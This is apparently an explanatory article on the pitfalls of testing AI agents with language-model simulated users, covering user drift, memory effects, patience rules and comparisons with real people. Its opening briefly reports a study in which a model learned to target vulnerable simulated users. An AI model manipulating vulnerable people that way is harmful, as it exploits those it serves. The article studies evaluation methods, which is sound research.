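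Researchers can approximate a simulated study of booking errors by having volunteers use made-up accounts. To study manipulation, they can search records of past conversations for harm that has already happened, which has the advantage of showing how real people respond. The simulated users were vulnerable in the way their designers imagined, so the study shows that a model can learn to target such people but doesn't measure how many of them there are.

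### Whose behaviour do the numbers describe?

All these measurements are exact for the simulated user, apart from chance variation that more runs can reduce, but they don't describe anyone else, including other simulated users. Zheng and colleagues kept one assistant, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and changed the language model that played the cook in 90 episodes. The assistant's success rate was 28.9% when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the cook, 23.3% with GPT-6 Astra, 21.1% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2% with Qwen3.8-27B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that smaller models may struggle with the complex instructions for playing a user.

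Wu and colleagues made a similar check on 60 of their tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 15% of them alone and 26.7% to 40% with a simulated partner, a gain of 12 to 25 points depending on which of four models played the partner. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, the gain was 13 points with one simulated partner and only 3 points, or two tasks, with another. So it is fairly clear that a simulated partner helps GPT-4.1, but how much it helps depends on which model plays the partner.

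Wu and colleagues also had people review 79 of the scenarios, and 91% passed. The reviewers judged whether the tasks were realistic and well constructed, but they didn't assess whether the simulated people behaved like real ones.

Zheng and colleagues did compare the behaviour of simulated cooks with that of people. The simulated cooks wrote messages of about the same length as people's (7.4 words against 5.9), but sent them at least 30 times as often. They replied to 79% of the assistant's messages within ten ticks, while people replied to 2%. An assistant that relies on asking questions could do very well with these cooks but get almost no answers from people.

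The study also found that its measure of advice quality agreed with people's preferences between assistants in 78.5% of comparisons. The researchers calculated those scores from the participants' own sessions, so the result supports the measure but doesn't show that simulated cooks would rank the assistants the same way.

For traits, the researchers compared the differences between groups. Faster cooks were slightly more efficient than cautious ones among both people (76.0% against 73.7%) and simulated users (11.5% against 9.9%), which gave a similarity score of 0.82 out of 1. This is a reasonable way to check the effect of changing a trait, but it doesn't account for people being about seven times as efficient as simulated users. The planned mistakes, which the software forced only on the simulated cooks, may explain some of that gap.

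## Does a language-model user stay the same person under two agents?

A study with simulated users isolates the agent's effect only if the same user works with both agents. Yang and colleagues' simulated cook meets this condition because they programmed it to wait half the time, and no agent can change that.

A prompted language model contains no such number. Suppose a company compares two health coaches, and the prompt describes the user as a 45-year-old woman who wants to get fitter. It leaves out whether she already exercises, how much free time she has, and whether she tends to finish what she starts. Her replies depend on all of these, so the model has to fill them in from the whole conversation, including the coach's messages. If one coach opens with a plan for interval sprints and the other with a ten-minute walk, the first conversation resembles ones that fairly fit people have and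 the second resembles ones that unfit people have. The same prompt can therefore produce a fairly fit woman with one coach and an unfit woman with the other.

In one sense, the simulated user's policy hasn't changed. The model and the prompt are the same with both coaches, so a given conversation always leads to the same probabilities for the next reply. But a real person's policy also depends on characteristics they had before the coach's first message, whereas a language model keeps inferring those characteristics as the conversation goes on. *The Illusion of Intervention*, a 2026 paper by a team that included several Google employees, examines this problem and calls it user drift: a change, between test conditions, in who the simulated user implicitly is.

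### How two identical coaches can get different scores

Let *L* stand for the traits in the prompt, *X* for the traits it leaves out, and *Y*(*a*) for the user's result with agent *a*. In a real trial with people who share the traits *L*, the average result with agent *a* is

Σ E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*, *L*] · P(*X* | *L*),

where the sum runs over all possible values of *X*. Each kind of person contributes their average result, weighted by how common they are. The weights don't depend on the agent, because chance alone decides who gets which one. In a simulated study, the average is

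Σ E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*, *L*] · P(*X* | *A* = *a*, *L*).

Here the weights do depend on the agent. Assigning agents at random doesn't remove this dependence, because the model fills in the user's missing traits after the assignment, when the agent's messages are already in its context.

Suppose half of the women who fit the company's prompt already exercise regularly. They have an 80% chance of exercising three times next week, and the others have a 20% chance, whichever coach they get. Neither coach has any effect. But the model plays an active woman in 30% of its conversations with the gentle coach and in 70% of those with the demanding one:

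| | Gentle coach | Demanding coach |
|---|---|---|
| Already active, real trial | 50% | 50% |
| Exercise three times, real trial | 50% | 50% |
| Already active, simulation | 30% | 70% |
| Exercise three times, simulation | 38% | 62% |

The demanding coach leads by 24 points in the simulation, entirely because of drift. Drift can also hide harm. If the demanding coach made every woman 10 points less likely to exercise, it would still lead by 14 points in the simulation.

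A real woman might adapt to a demanding coach by learning to ask for easier sessions, but meeting the coach today can't change whether she exercised regularly last year. If a simulated user's exercise history changes with the coach, that is user drift, not adaptation. Adaptation is part of the total effect, whereas drift biases both the total effect and the fixed-user effect because it puts different people in the two groups.

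A transcript alone often can't show which of the two has happened. If the simulated woman writes longer messages to the demanding coach, she may have learned that it needs more detail, or the model may have started to play a more careful woman.

### Evidence of drift

Gui and Toubia (2023) described the problem earlier, using shopping, in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They took 40 supermarket products and varied each price in 11 steps, from zero to twice the normal price. They had GPT-4o mini play a customer who sees the price, and asked what the product had cost on the last visit. When today's price was higher, the model gave a higher past price. It also gave a higher price for a competing product and more days until the expiry date. An experiment that changes only today's price can't change any of these, but they may well vary together in ordinary shops, and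 the model learned mostly from non-experimental data.

Gui and Toubia also asked whether the simulated customer would buy the product, and put similar questions to 991 Americans. The Americans bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even excluding the price of zero. In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Gui and Toubia reported implausibly flat demand curves. Drift could explain both results, since a customer who assumes that rival products are expensive too has less reason to refuse a high price, and a very low price may suggest that the food is about to expire. But the model may also respond unrealistically to prices for other reasons.

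An assistant's messages probably reveal more about the user than a price does, because assistants normally tailor their messages to the person. *The Illusion of Intervention* tested for drift in a survey and in two kinds of conversation. In the survey, each simulated respondent was given the age and sex of a real respondent and read one of two statements. One argued that border security should be a top concern, the other that enforcement should matter less than reform. The simulated respondent then rated reducing illegal immigration as a high or low priority. In the conversations, an agent instructed to be biased for or against a book or film discussed it with the simulated user for several turns. The user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it, from 1 to 4.

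Six language models each played the user. For each setting, the researchers ran 100 personas 30 times under both conditions, except with Gemini 3 Flash, where they ran 10 personas 5 times.

To detect drift, the researchers used negative control outcomes, a tool from epidemiology. These are outcomes the treatment shouldn't affect, so a difference between the two conditions suggests the groups differ in some other way. They asked the simulated users about their race, citizenship, political party and ideology. In the conversations they also asked whether the user had already heard of the title, and in the survey they asked about five other political priorities. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

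They measured the differences by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares in the two conditions. It is 0 if the two conditions have the same distribution of answers and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the health example, a question about past exercise would give (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, so 40% of the answers in one condition would have to change to match the distribution in the other.

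The distances were substantial for most models. In the survey, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, drifted much more than the others. With films, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted. The researchers suggest that models good at inferring a person from clues drift more, which fits the film results but not the survey. If they are right, better models won't solve the problem on their own. GPT-OSS-20B also often refused to answer in some settings, which can hide drift when most of a group refuses.

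Some of the measured distance may be sampling noise rather than drift, because the total variation distance between two samples is almost never exactly zero, even when both come from the same distribution. With five equally common answers and 50 independent responses per condition, as for Gemini 3 Flash, chance would produce a distance of about 0.16. With 3,000 responses it would produce only about 0.02, so the noise matters little for the other models.

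Some of the control questions are also doubtful because the statement could change a real person's answer. Someone who has just read that border security is vital for national security may well give terrorism a higher priority. Race and citizenship are safer controls because no statement can change them, but they can miss drift in the traits that matter. In the book conversations, some models' demographic answers barely differed between conditions, but Qwen3-30B's answers about whether the user had heard of the book did differ.

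The two agents in this study also differed more than most companies' versions would, since one praised a book and the other criticized it. Two calendar assistants that differ only in a confirmation question would probably cause less drift, but the question's effect may also be small, so even a little drift could change the result.

### Can a fuller persona hold the user still?

The obvious fix is to write the missing traits into the prompt, which the researchers did in rounds. In each round, they asked the simulated user about two more traits, added the answers to the persona, and restarted both conditions with the same fuller description. They began with region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance, then moved to 20 questions a language model wrote for the setting, such as which cable news network the person watches or whether they read reviews before choosing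 a book.

In the survey, this eventually reduced drift, but with several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, drift increased first. The increase came with region, income, education and marital status, traits that researchers usually put in a persona. One possible reason is that a generic trait gives the model more to combine with the statement. For example, a Southerner may suggest one kind of voter after reading an argument for border security and another after reading the opposite argument. Religion and the questions written for the setting brought drift back down.

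In the conversations, the repair clearly helped Gemma 4 31B with both books and films, but it did little for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding traits also lengthens the prompt, which can make a model perform worse. Each extra trait narrows the range of people the model plays, so the simulated users may match each other better but represent the public less well.

The measured effect of the statements and agents changed during the early rounds and then levelled off, which the researchers take as evidence that drift had distorted the first estimates. But a statement could change some of the added traits, such as the answer to "Do you believe the US borders are currently secure?" A statement about border security may change a real person's answer, and through it the priority they give to immigration. Writing the same answer into the persona for both conditions removes this effect, so the final estimate may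 leave out real persuasion as well as drift. Facts about the past, such as how many books someone read last year, don't have this problem.

Gui and Toubia found that extra traits can also make a simulated customer less realistic. They gave simulated customers the traits of real survey participants, added more traits in 12 stages, and compared the simulated purchases with the participants' choices. With 14 demographic traits, the simulated chance of buying a product was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. The error rose again to about 20 points as they added risk aversion, numeracy, environmental attitudes and other measures.

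They attribute this to the model giving too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they specified that a rival drink cost $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost that much or less, and never if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price. But they added the traits in only one order, so we can't tell whether the error rose because there were too many traits or because those particular traits were unhelpful.

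Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that the researchers draw the price at random and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. The error fell with every GPT model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 53 points to 40, which is still large. They also asked the model to predict customers' behavior as an expert instead of playing a customer, which may account for some of the improvement.

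The health company could likewise tell the model that a lottery decided which coach the woman got. This is easy enough to be worth trying, but Gui and Toubia tested it only with single questions. In a conversation, the coach's later messages also respond to what the woman has written. The model's replies would have to depend on the coach's answers to her but not on what the choice of coach seems to imply about her.

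### When the agent's reply serves as the user's memory

Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* that a simulated user can behave very differently with assistants that do their job equally well, even when the user has an exact task and no opinions to give.

The researchers wrote 500 travel-booking tasks, each with between 11 and 38 steps. For example, the simulated user might have to ask for a hotel room on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, and book a train for whichever day had a room, or try taxis if every train was full. A script decided which bookings succeeded, and the user learned the outcome only from the assistant's reply. The researchers counted a task as a success only if the user made every request in the right order with the right details.

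They kept the simulated user (Qwen3 235B) and the model behind the assistant the same, set the randomness of both to zero, and changed only how the assistant worded its replies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a remedy called ReUST:

| Assistant's reply | Ordinary prompt | ReUST |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure, with the name of the task | 62.8 | 96.0 |
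| Success or failure only | 72.6 | 93.2 |
| Repeats the details of the attempt | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Lists everything tried so far | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| Repeats the attempt and suggests alternatives | 90.0 | 93.4 |

The success rate was 30 points higher in the third row than in the first. The percentages imply that the user completed 154 tasks with the third assistant that it had failed with the first, and failed only about four that it had completed with the first, so chance can't explain the difference. In a separate check of the conversations, a language-model judge found errors in fewer than 0.4% of the assistant's actions. A benchmark that counts every failed task against the agent would have shown a large difference between two equally competent assistants.

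Teja and colleagues explain that the assistant's reply acts as an external memory. In one conversation, the user gave up on taxis after trying three of five car models when the assistant named only the task. When the assistant repeated each model, the user went on to try the fourth, which was available. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the user had the full transcript in every case. An assistant that lists everything tried so far should also be the best memory, but it came third, behind both assistants that repeated only the latest attempt.

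Some of the effect may also be genuine, since people lose track of what they have tried and an assistant that repeats the last attempt could help them. But these 30 points depend on Qwen3's memory, so they don't show how much people would benefit, which depends on their own memory.

With ReUST, the simulated user writes a private note before each message, recording the current task, what it has tried, how the last attempt turned out, what is left and what to do next. The gap between the best and worst of the five assistants shrank from 30 points to 5.4, and the standard deviation across the five fell from 12.4 to 2.0. The result depended on what the note recorded. A version that listed the options tried and left, but not whether the last attempt had worked, scored 35.0% with the second assistant, because in half the tasks the user kept asking for other cars after booking a taxi.

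The remedy also needs a capable model. It raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.1 from 84.6% to 97.4%, but lowered that of the much smaller Qwen3 32B from 25.2% to 16.8%. The remaining 5.4 points would still be too much for a study comparing two agents that differ by 3 points. The note tracks the user's progress through a task, so it wouldn't stop the model from inferring a different age or temperament.

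### What should a study report?

*The Illusion of Intervention* recommends treating experiments with language-model users as observational studies by default. Researchers would then have to give evidence that the users were comparable, as they would if people had chosen their own agent.

The calendar company could check for drift most directly by asking the simulated users control questions after they talk to each version. These should be about facts that affect the score but that neither version could change, such as how many meetings the user had last week or whether they had used an assistant before. The company should also run version A twice to see how much the answers differ by chance. If they differ more between A and B than between the two runs of A, the users have probably drifted. Otherwise, the company has ruled out drift only in the traits it asked about.

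The company should also report the simulated user's mistakes separately for each version. The comparison may still be fair if those mistakes block 13% of tasks with both versions, but if they block 5% with one and 21% with the other, they alone could decide which version wins. Repeating the test with differently worded replies would show whether a version's lead depends on what it does or on how well its messages remind the user what to do next.

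The source of the personas also matters. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) describes an earlier system, SimAB, that generated its personas from screenshots of the designs under test. Personas made separately for each design would put different people in the two groups from the start. Even a shared set might include too many people who care about the differences between the designs. The 2026 paper builds its personas from records of real behaviour, without using the designs.

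A related problem arises if the company labels users in its records by how their conversations went. Suppose it trains a simulated user on version A's logs and labels some customers "frustrated" when A's repeated questions had frustrated them. A simulated customer with that label may complain to version B however well B behaves, which would make B look worse because of A's faults. Labels should therefore describe only what the company knew before the conversation began.

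None of these checks can show how people would respond to an agent unlike any they have used. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* notes that researchers can't verify the necessary conditions for a new treatment, and that the conditions become less plausible the more the treatment differs from past experiments.

A company that mainly needs a fixed user can have a program make some of the user's decisions instead of the language model. The program could draw the user's traits in advance and decide whether the user reads a confirmation message, leaving the model only to word the reply. The simulated phone in Barres and colleagues' telecom tasks works partly this way, since the model can't report a signal that the phone doesn't have. But someone has to write rules for every decision the program makes, including what the user does when version B moves a meeting to the wrong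 day.

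## Can user adaptation itself be simulated?

A program that controls whether a simulated user reads a confirmation message can also change that behavior as the user gains experience. The calendar company could then test version B on the same simulated users twice, first with learning switched off, which would show how B does with old habits, and then with learning switched on, which would show how it does once users have adapted. Together with A's score, these results would give both parts of the total effect. The comparison is fair even when users learn, as long as they start with the same habits in both versions and follow the same rule for changing them.

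That rule has to specify what the user notices, how quickly their habits change, and what the new habits are. Suppose version B makes a wrong move on 40% of loose requests, users notice half of these moves, and each one they notice gives a 25% chance that they switch to careful requests for good. Then the chance of switching is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5% per request, and 64% of users will have switched after 20 requests. If users notice every wrong move, the figure is 88%. If people respond to mistakes by abandoning the assistant instead, these percentages are the share of users lost, and the product has failed.

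### A person who may switch to the robot's way

Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) used a simple rule of this kind in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. In their task, a person uses a joystick to tell a robot arm which of two bottles to clear from a table first. The person wants the left bottle, but the robot has information that the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left is too heavy. The joystick only sends requests, which the robot can ignore.

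At each step, the person has a plan for reaching one of the bottles, and so does the robot. If the plans differ, the rule is

P(person switches to the robot's plan) = α,
P(person keeps their own plan) = 1 − α.

The number α, which Nikolaidis and colleagues call adaptability, lies between 0 and 1. The person guesses the robot's plan from its last *k* moves, so the model is called "bounded-memory". If a person heading left infers from those moves that the robot is heading right with probability *q*, they switch with probability α × *q*. The table follows two people who remember only one move. It assumes that a forward move fits both bottles equally well and that a move to the right fits only the right bottle.

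| Robot's move | *q* | Chance that the person still wants the left bottle, α = 0 | The same, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5 | 100% | 62.5% |
| Right | 1 | 100% | 15.6% |
| Right | 1 | 100% | 3.9% |

The model assumes that the person notices the robot's latest moves and adapts towards whatever the robot seems to be doing, at a speed set by α. The assumption about direction is the most restrictive. It means the person can't invent a third way of working or compensate for the agent's faults, the way Smith and Kantor's searchers compensated for a degraded search system. Because the person remembers only one move, they also form no lasting habit. If the robot turned left again, someone with an adaptability of 0.75 would follow it back just as readily. The model therefore describes how people give way during a task better than it describes the habits that calendar users form over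 a week.

The robot has to estimate how adaptable its partner is. Suppose it starts by considering the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. It moves right, and the person keeps pushing the joystick left. If the joystick reveals the person's plan exactly, the probabilities of the five values become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0, and the person's expected adaptability drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. In the robot's planning, the better bottle is worth 11 points, the other is worth 10, and each step of clear disagreement subtracts 0.32. The extra point therefore outweighs about three steps of disagreement, and the robot gives way to people who seem unlikely to adapt within that time.

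In a simulation, setting the user's adaptability, α, to zero turns adaptation off. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person with α = 0 gets the left bottle from both this robot and one that always follows the person. Each robot earns 10 points, so the fixed-user effect is zero. If a person with α = 0.75 ends up with the right bottle when this robot guides them, it earns 11 points while the other still earns 10, and the whole advantage comes from adaptation. In the study's own simulations, scores averaged over 1,000 runs also rose with adaptability. Even stubborn users sometimes got the better bottle, because the arm was already close to it by the time the robot recognised that they were stubborn. But the simulated users switched by exactly the rule the robot assumed, so the simulations couldn't show whether real people follow that rule.

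Nikolaidis and colleagues then tested the robot with 51 people. They asked each participant which bottle they wanted first, then made the other one the better choice. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. One robot always went for the better bottle, one always followed the person, and one used the adaptation model.

Of the 16 people whose robot used the model, 12 steered towards the better bottle in at least one trial, and 9 did so in the last. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot always followed them changed their minds. Only one person who changed with the model-based robot gave a reason unrelated to the robot, so most of the difference was probably a response to its behaviour. People with the model-based robot rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than people whose robot ignored them. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those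 of people whose robot always followed them, though the groups may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

These results support building a robot that expects some people to adapt, but they are weaker evidence for the model's rule that people switch with a constant probability at each step, which the comparison between robots doesn't show. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that most people who changed their minds were reacting to the robot's previous move, which fits a one-step memory. The three people who went to the better bottle earlier but not in the last trial could have become more stubborn, which the model rules out. They could also have been moderately adaptable and switched one time but not the next. Participants also had little reason to care which bottle came first, and the researchers had told this group that the robot had "a mind of its own". People with firm views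 about when they hold meetings may adapt less.

### A shop assistant that is bad on purpose

A rule fitted to recordings may fail with a new agent, because the recordings show only how people behaved with the old one. One way to check is to record people with two very different agents, build the simulated user from one set of recordings, and see whether it behaves with the other agent as people did.

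In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) call this counterfactual validation. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with an assistant, and collected 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately poor one. They told the poor one to misread keywords subtly and dwell on irrelevant trivia, and gave it a worse product search. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn.

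The two assistants did produce different experiences. The average satisfaction score was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, and the average frustration scores were 0.06 and 0.16. People accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

The Google team built three simulated shoppers. The first was a Gemini model instructed, among other things, to leave if it got too annoyed. The second received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash, fine-tuned on the human conversations to predict each message a shopper wrote. For the main test, the researchers gave the last two only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one.

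The fine-tuned shopper and the one given examples had learned only from conversations with the good assistant. With the bad assistant, both became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted shopper mostly stayed polite and patient, according to *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary on Google's research site. The shopper given examples also adjusted to the good assistant when its examples came only from the bad one. There were too few conversations with the bad assistant to fine-tune a model.

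This is encouraging, because an assistant's designers often want to test something that no customer has used yet. But the measure of frustration is weak, because a language model judged it from the text, and its ratings correlated only slightly with the shoppers' own reports (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Human judges who read the conversations did no better, at 0.12. The model also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. So the simulated shoppers wrote like frustrated people, which may be enough to test a shop assistant but is weak evidence of what a real shopper would feel.

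They also remained easy to recognise as simulated. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler one that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Fine-tuning did remove the more obvious signs. A classifier trained to detect the prompted shopper classified nearly all of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations as human.

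The test covers only one kind of bad assistant, and Meshi and colleagues note that a wordy or repetitive one might get a different response. The test also covers only behaviour within a conversation, so a shopper who complains about a bad recommendation may be following the same rule as before. It also doesn't rule out user drift towards a more irritable person.

### Agents that repeat or avoid a known mistake

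Researchers can use a more specific test with coding agents, because programmers often object to particular actions. Kim, Wu and Kim (*SWE-WhatIf*, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Since the recorded messages may not fit what a new agent does, a language model reads each session and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request.

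In one session, for example, a programmer asked for a small change to a command-line tool and then had it reviewed. The review suggested adding a hint for users, and the programmer asked for the hint if it was a small job. The list records this request with the condition that a review suggests the hint. The simulated programmer asked for the hint in a replay where the review suggested it, but not in one where a new agent's review didn't.

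To test adaptation, Kim and colleagues had a language model find the actions that each programmer had objected to. They then instructed one version of the same coding agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. For example, if the recorded agent had committed every staged change without asking, the first version would do so again, while the second would ask which changes to commit. A faithful simulated user should object more to the first version than to the second.

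The score for a replay is the percentage of the user's goals that the agent met, multiplied by

(*n*real + 1) / (*n*sim + 1),

where *n*real and *n*sim are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals and the real user sent five messages, the score is 120 when the simulated user sends three and 60 when it sends seven. Each agent replayed each session twice. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the agent that avoided the mistakes scored higher, with ties counting as half, so a simulated user that doesn't care either way should give about 50.

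Kim and colleagues compared their simulated user with three others. The goal-prompted one has the list of wants without the conditions. SWE-Interact plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. SWE-Together has the programmer's recorded messages and a description of when to send each. The table gives the win rates and the percentage of replays that contained each kind of error at least once:

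| Simulated user | Win rate | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Let the agent carry on wrongly | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 55.1 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| SWE-Interact | 50.6 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 3.4 | 23.6 |
| SWE-Together | 55.6 | 12.9 | 44.9 | 96.1 | 35.4 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 66.3 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 5.6 | 21.3 |

The errors explain much of the pattern. The goal-prompted user tended to state everything it wanted in its first messages, which left the careless agent little chance to go wrong. SWE-Together had no suitable message when the agent left the recorded path, so it mostly told the agent to continue. Yet on the original recordings, its replies were nearly as close to the real ones as SWE-WhatIf's (51.3 against 53.2 out of 100). A simulated user can therefore copy a known conversation quite well and still be of little use with a new agent.

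SWE-WhatIf is the only one of these four with a win rate significantly above chance. The tests compared each simulator only with chance, so its lead over SWE-Together is less certain than it looks. The careful agent scored lower than the careless one in 23 of the 89 sessions. We don't know how many of these were due to the simulated user, because even the real programmers wouldn't have produced a win rate of 100. More than half of the SWE-WhatIf replays contained a request for work that the programmer had never wanted. A language model did the labelling, and its agreement with one of the researchers was good but not excellent (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

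Sixteen users of coding agents also read replays of their own sessions. They said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Three said that their simulated selves kept insisting on something when they would not have. In those cases the simulation failed to adapt as a person might, by settling for less after seeing that an agent can't or won't do something.

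How users respond to events can also affect which agent ranks first. Kim and colleagues ran five models on 58 of the sessions. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on something that came up during the session, and fourth on the 23 tasks in which at least one did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on the first group and first on the second. The two groups contain different tasks and each model ran only once per task, so something else may explain the difference, but using a simulated user who never raises a new request could well lead a study to rank the wrong agent first.

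Like the shopping test, this one checks whether a user's existing preferences lead to sensible replies in new situations. SWE-WhatIf deliberately ignores anything the recorded user gave no opinion on, and its list of what the programmer wants stays fixed as the programmer gets used to the agent. Testing a model of learning would require recordings of the same people over weeks. The calendar company could fit a learning rule to the first month of data from people using version A, then check whether it predicts how quickly people randomly assigned version B change their requests.

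### People who stopped answering sooner

A simulated user can also lack a response because nobody thought to include it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask better questions before it generates an image. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description of the image. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

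Some simulated users answered every question and others ran out of patience. If the assistant could ask at most *B* questions, the probability that an impatient user answered no more than *b* of them was

P(patience ≤ *b*) = (*b* / *B*)^1.5.

With ten questions allowed, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth and answers about 6.5 on average. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the questions. In the tests, the researchers drew one patience value for each image and used it with every assistant. This made the comparison fairer but prevented a better assistant from changing when the user stopped.

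In simulation, training with patient users raised the share of hidden details an assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail and the user answered every question. With impatient users, this assistant still recovered 69.1%, while a version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%, so practising with them gave no advantage. When they couldn't ask questions, the trained assistants did no better or only slightly better than the untrained one, so nearly all of the gain came from the questions. Some of that gain may have come from the simulated user giving more than one detail at a time, against its instructions, since 31% of its answers to the assistant trained with patient users contained two or more hidden details.

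The researchers then ran a preregistered study with people and analysed 456 rounds by 76 participants. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order. The results were:

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
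|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity, final description to reference description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, generated image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gains come from comparing the final result with what the participant's first request would have produced, using a neural network's measure of similarity. So the benefit of training carried over to people, at least on this measure. The impatience formula did much worse. With a 15-question limit, it predicts about nine or ten answers with either assistant, but people gave far fewer, and the number depended on the assistant.

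Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which happens sooner when the questions are good. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people may have stopped because each exchange took more effort. Better results don't show which explanation is right, since good questions would improve the image even if people found them tiring.

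It's also unclear whether this is adaptation in the strict sense. Someone whose rule is "stop when nothing important is missing" will answer fewer questions from a better assistant without changing the rule. If people had instead learned over several rounds that the trained assistant needed less help, they should have answered fewer questions in their third round with it than in their first, but the study reports only averages across rounds. Either way, the simulated user had the wrong rule for stopping.

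For their main result, Pranav M R and colleagues mostly compare the assistants after adjusting for the number of questions answered, which gives the trained assistant an advantage of 0.0337 for descriptions and 0.0141 for images. The unadjusted differences in the table are about half as large, 0.0173 and 0.0075. The adjusted figures compare the assistants as if people answered equally many questions from each, but the assistant influences how many they answer, so the adjustment can introduce the bias that Robins and Greenland described. For example, a person who answers four questions from the trained assistant may be unusually patient, while four is close to the average with the untrained one. The unadjusted figures are therefore the better guide to what users would gain from the trained assistant. The advantage is statistically significant with or without the adjustment.

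The researchers propose making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing, which the program can measure because it hid the details. For example, the user might have a 10% chance of stopping after each answer while most details are missing and a 50% chance once most are known. These probabilities would have to come from data on real people. One could fit them to the rounds with the untrained assistant, then check whether the new rule predicts the 2.81 answers that people gave to the trained one.

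## Do results with simulated partners hold with people in games and shared control?

The trained image assistant helped people as well as simulated users, even though the simulated users had the wrong rule for when to stop. Several studies of games and shared control also allow a comparison between simulated partners and people. Some of them use Overcooked, the game in which Yang and colleagues left testing with people to future work.

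A result can hold in a weaker or a stronger sense. Suppose three agents deliver 8, 6 and 5 soups per game with a simulated partner, and 7, 4 and 6 with people. The first agent still beats the second, so the direction of that comparison holds, but the full ranking doesn't because the second and third agents swap places. The size of a lead can also change while the ranking holds, as in Bernard and Balog's example.

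### Does the better agent stay better?

Carroll and colleagues compared agents in five small kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on a direction around a loop. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different tasks. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the middle counter is quicker than carrying them around it. For each kitchen, the researchers split about 16 recorded games between people into two halves and trained a clone on each half. They used one clone to train an agent and the other to test it.

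They tested an agent trained by self-play, one from a group of three that practised with each other, and a "human-aware" one trained as a best response to the first clone. When paired with the second clone, the human-aware agent did far better overall than the other two.

Then 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of these kinds of agent. The human-aware agent again had the highest average score, significantly above the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the group-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Carroll and colleagues describe this as the same pattern, "though less strongly".

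Carroll and colleagues speculate that the gap shrank because people adapted to the self-play agents, but they didn't measure this. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying a soup keeps trying to step right and then down, even when its partner is in the way. People can learn to keep clear, but the clone can't. The study could have tested this explanation by checking whether scores with the self-play agents rose more during a game than scores with the human-aware one.

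Two other explanations are just as plausible. The human-aware agent, like Yang and colleagues' clone-trained agents, was trained with a program much like the simulated partner it was tested with, so its advantage should shrink with people even if nobody adapts. The agents in the trial with people were also trained with older settings, because the researchers improved the settings afterwards and reran only the simulations.

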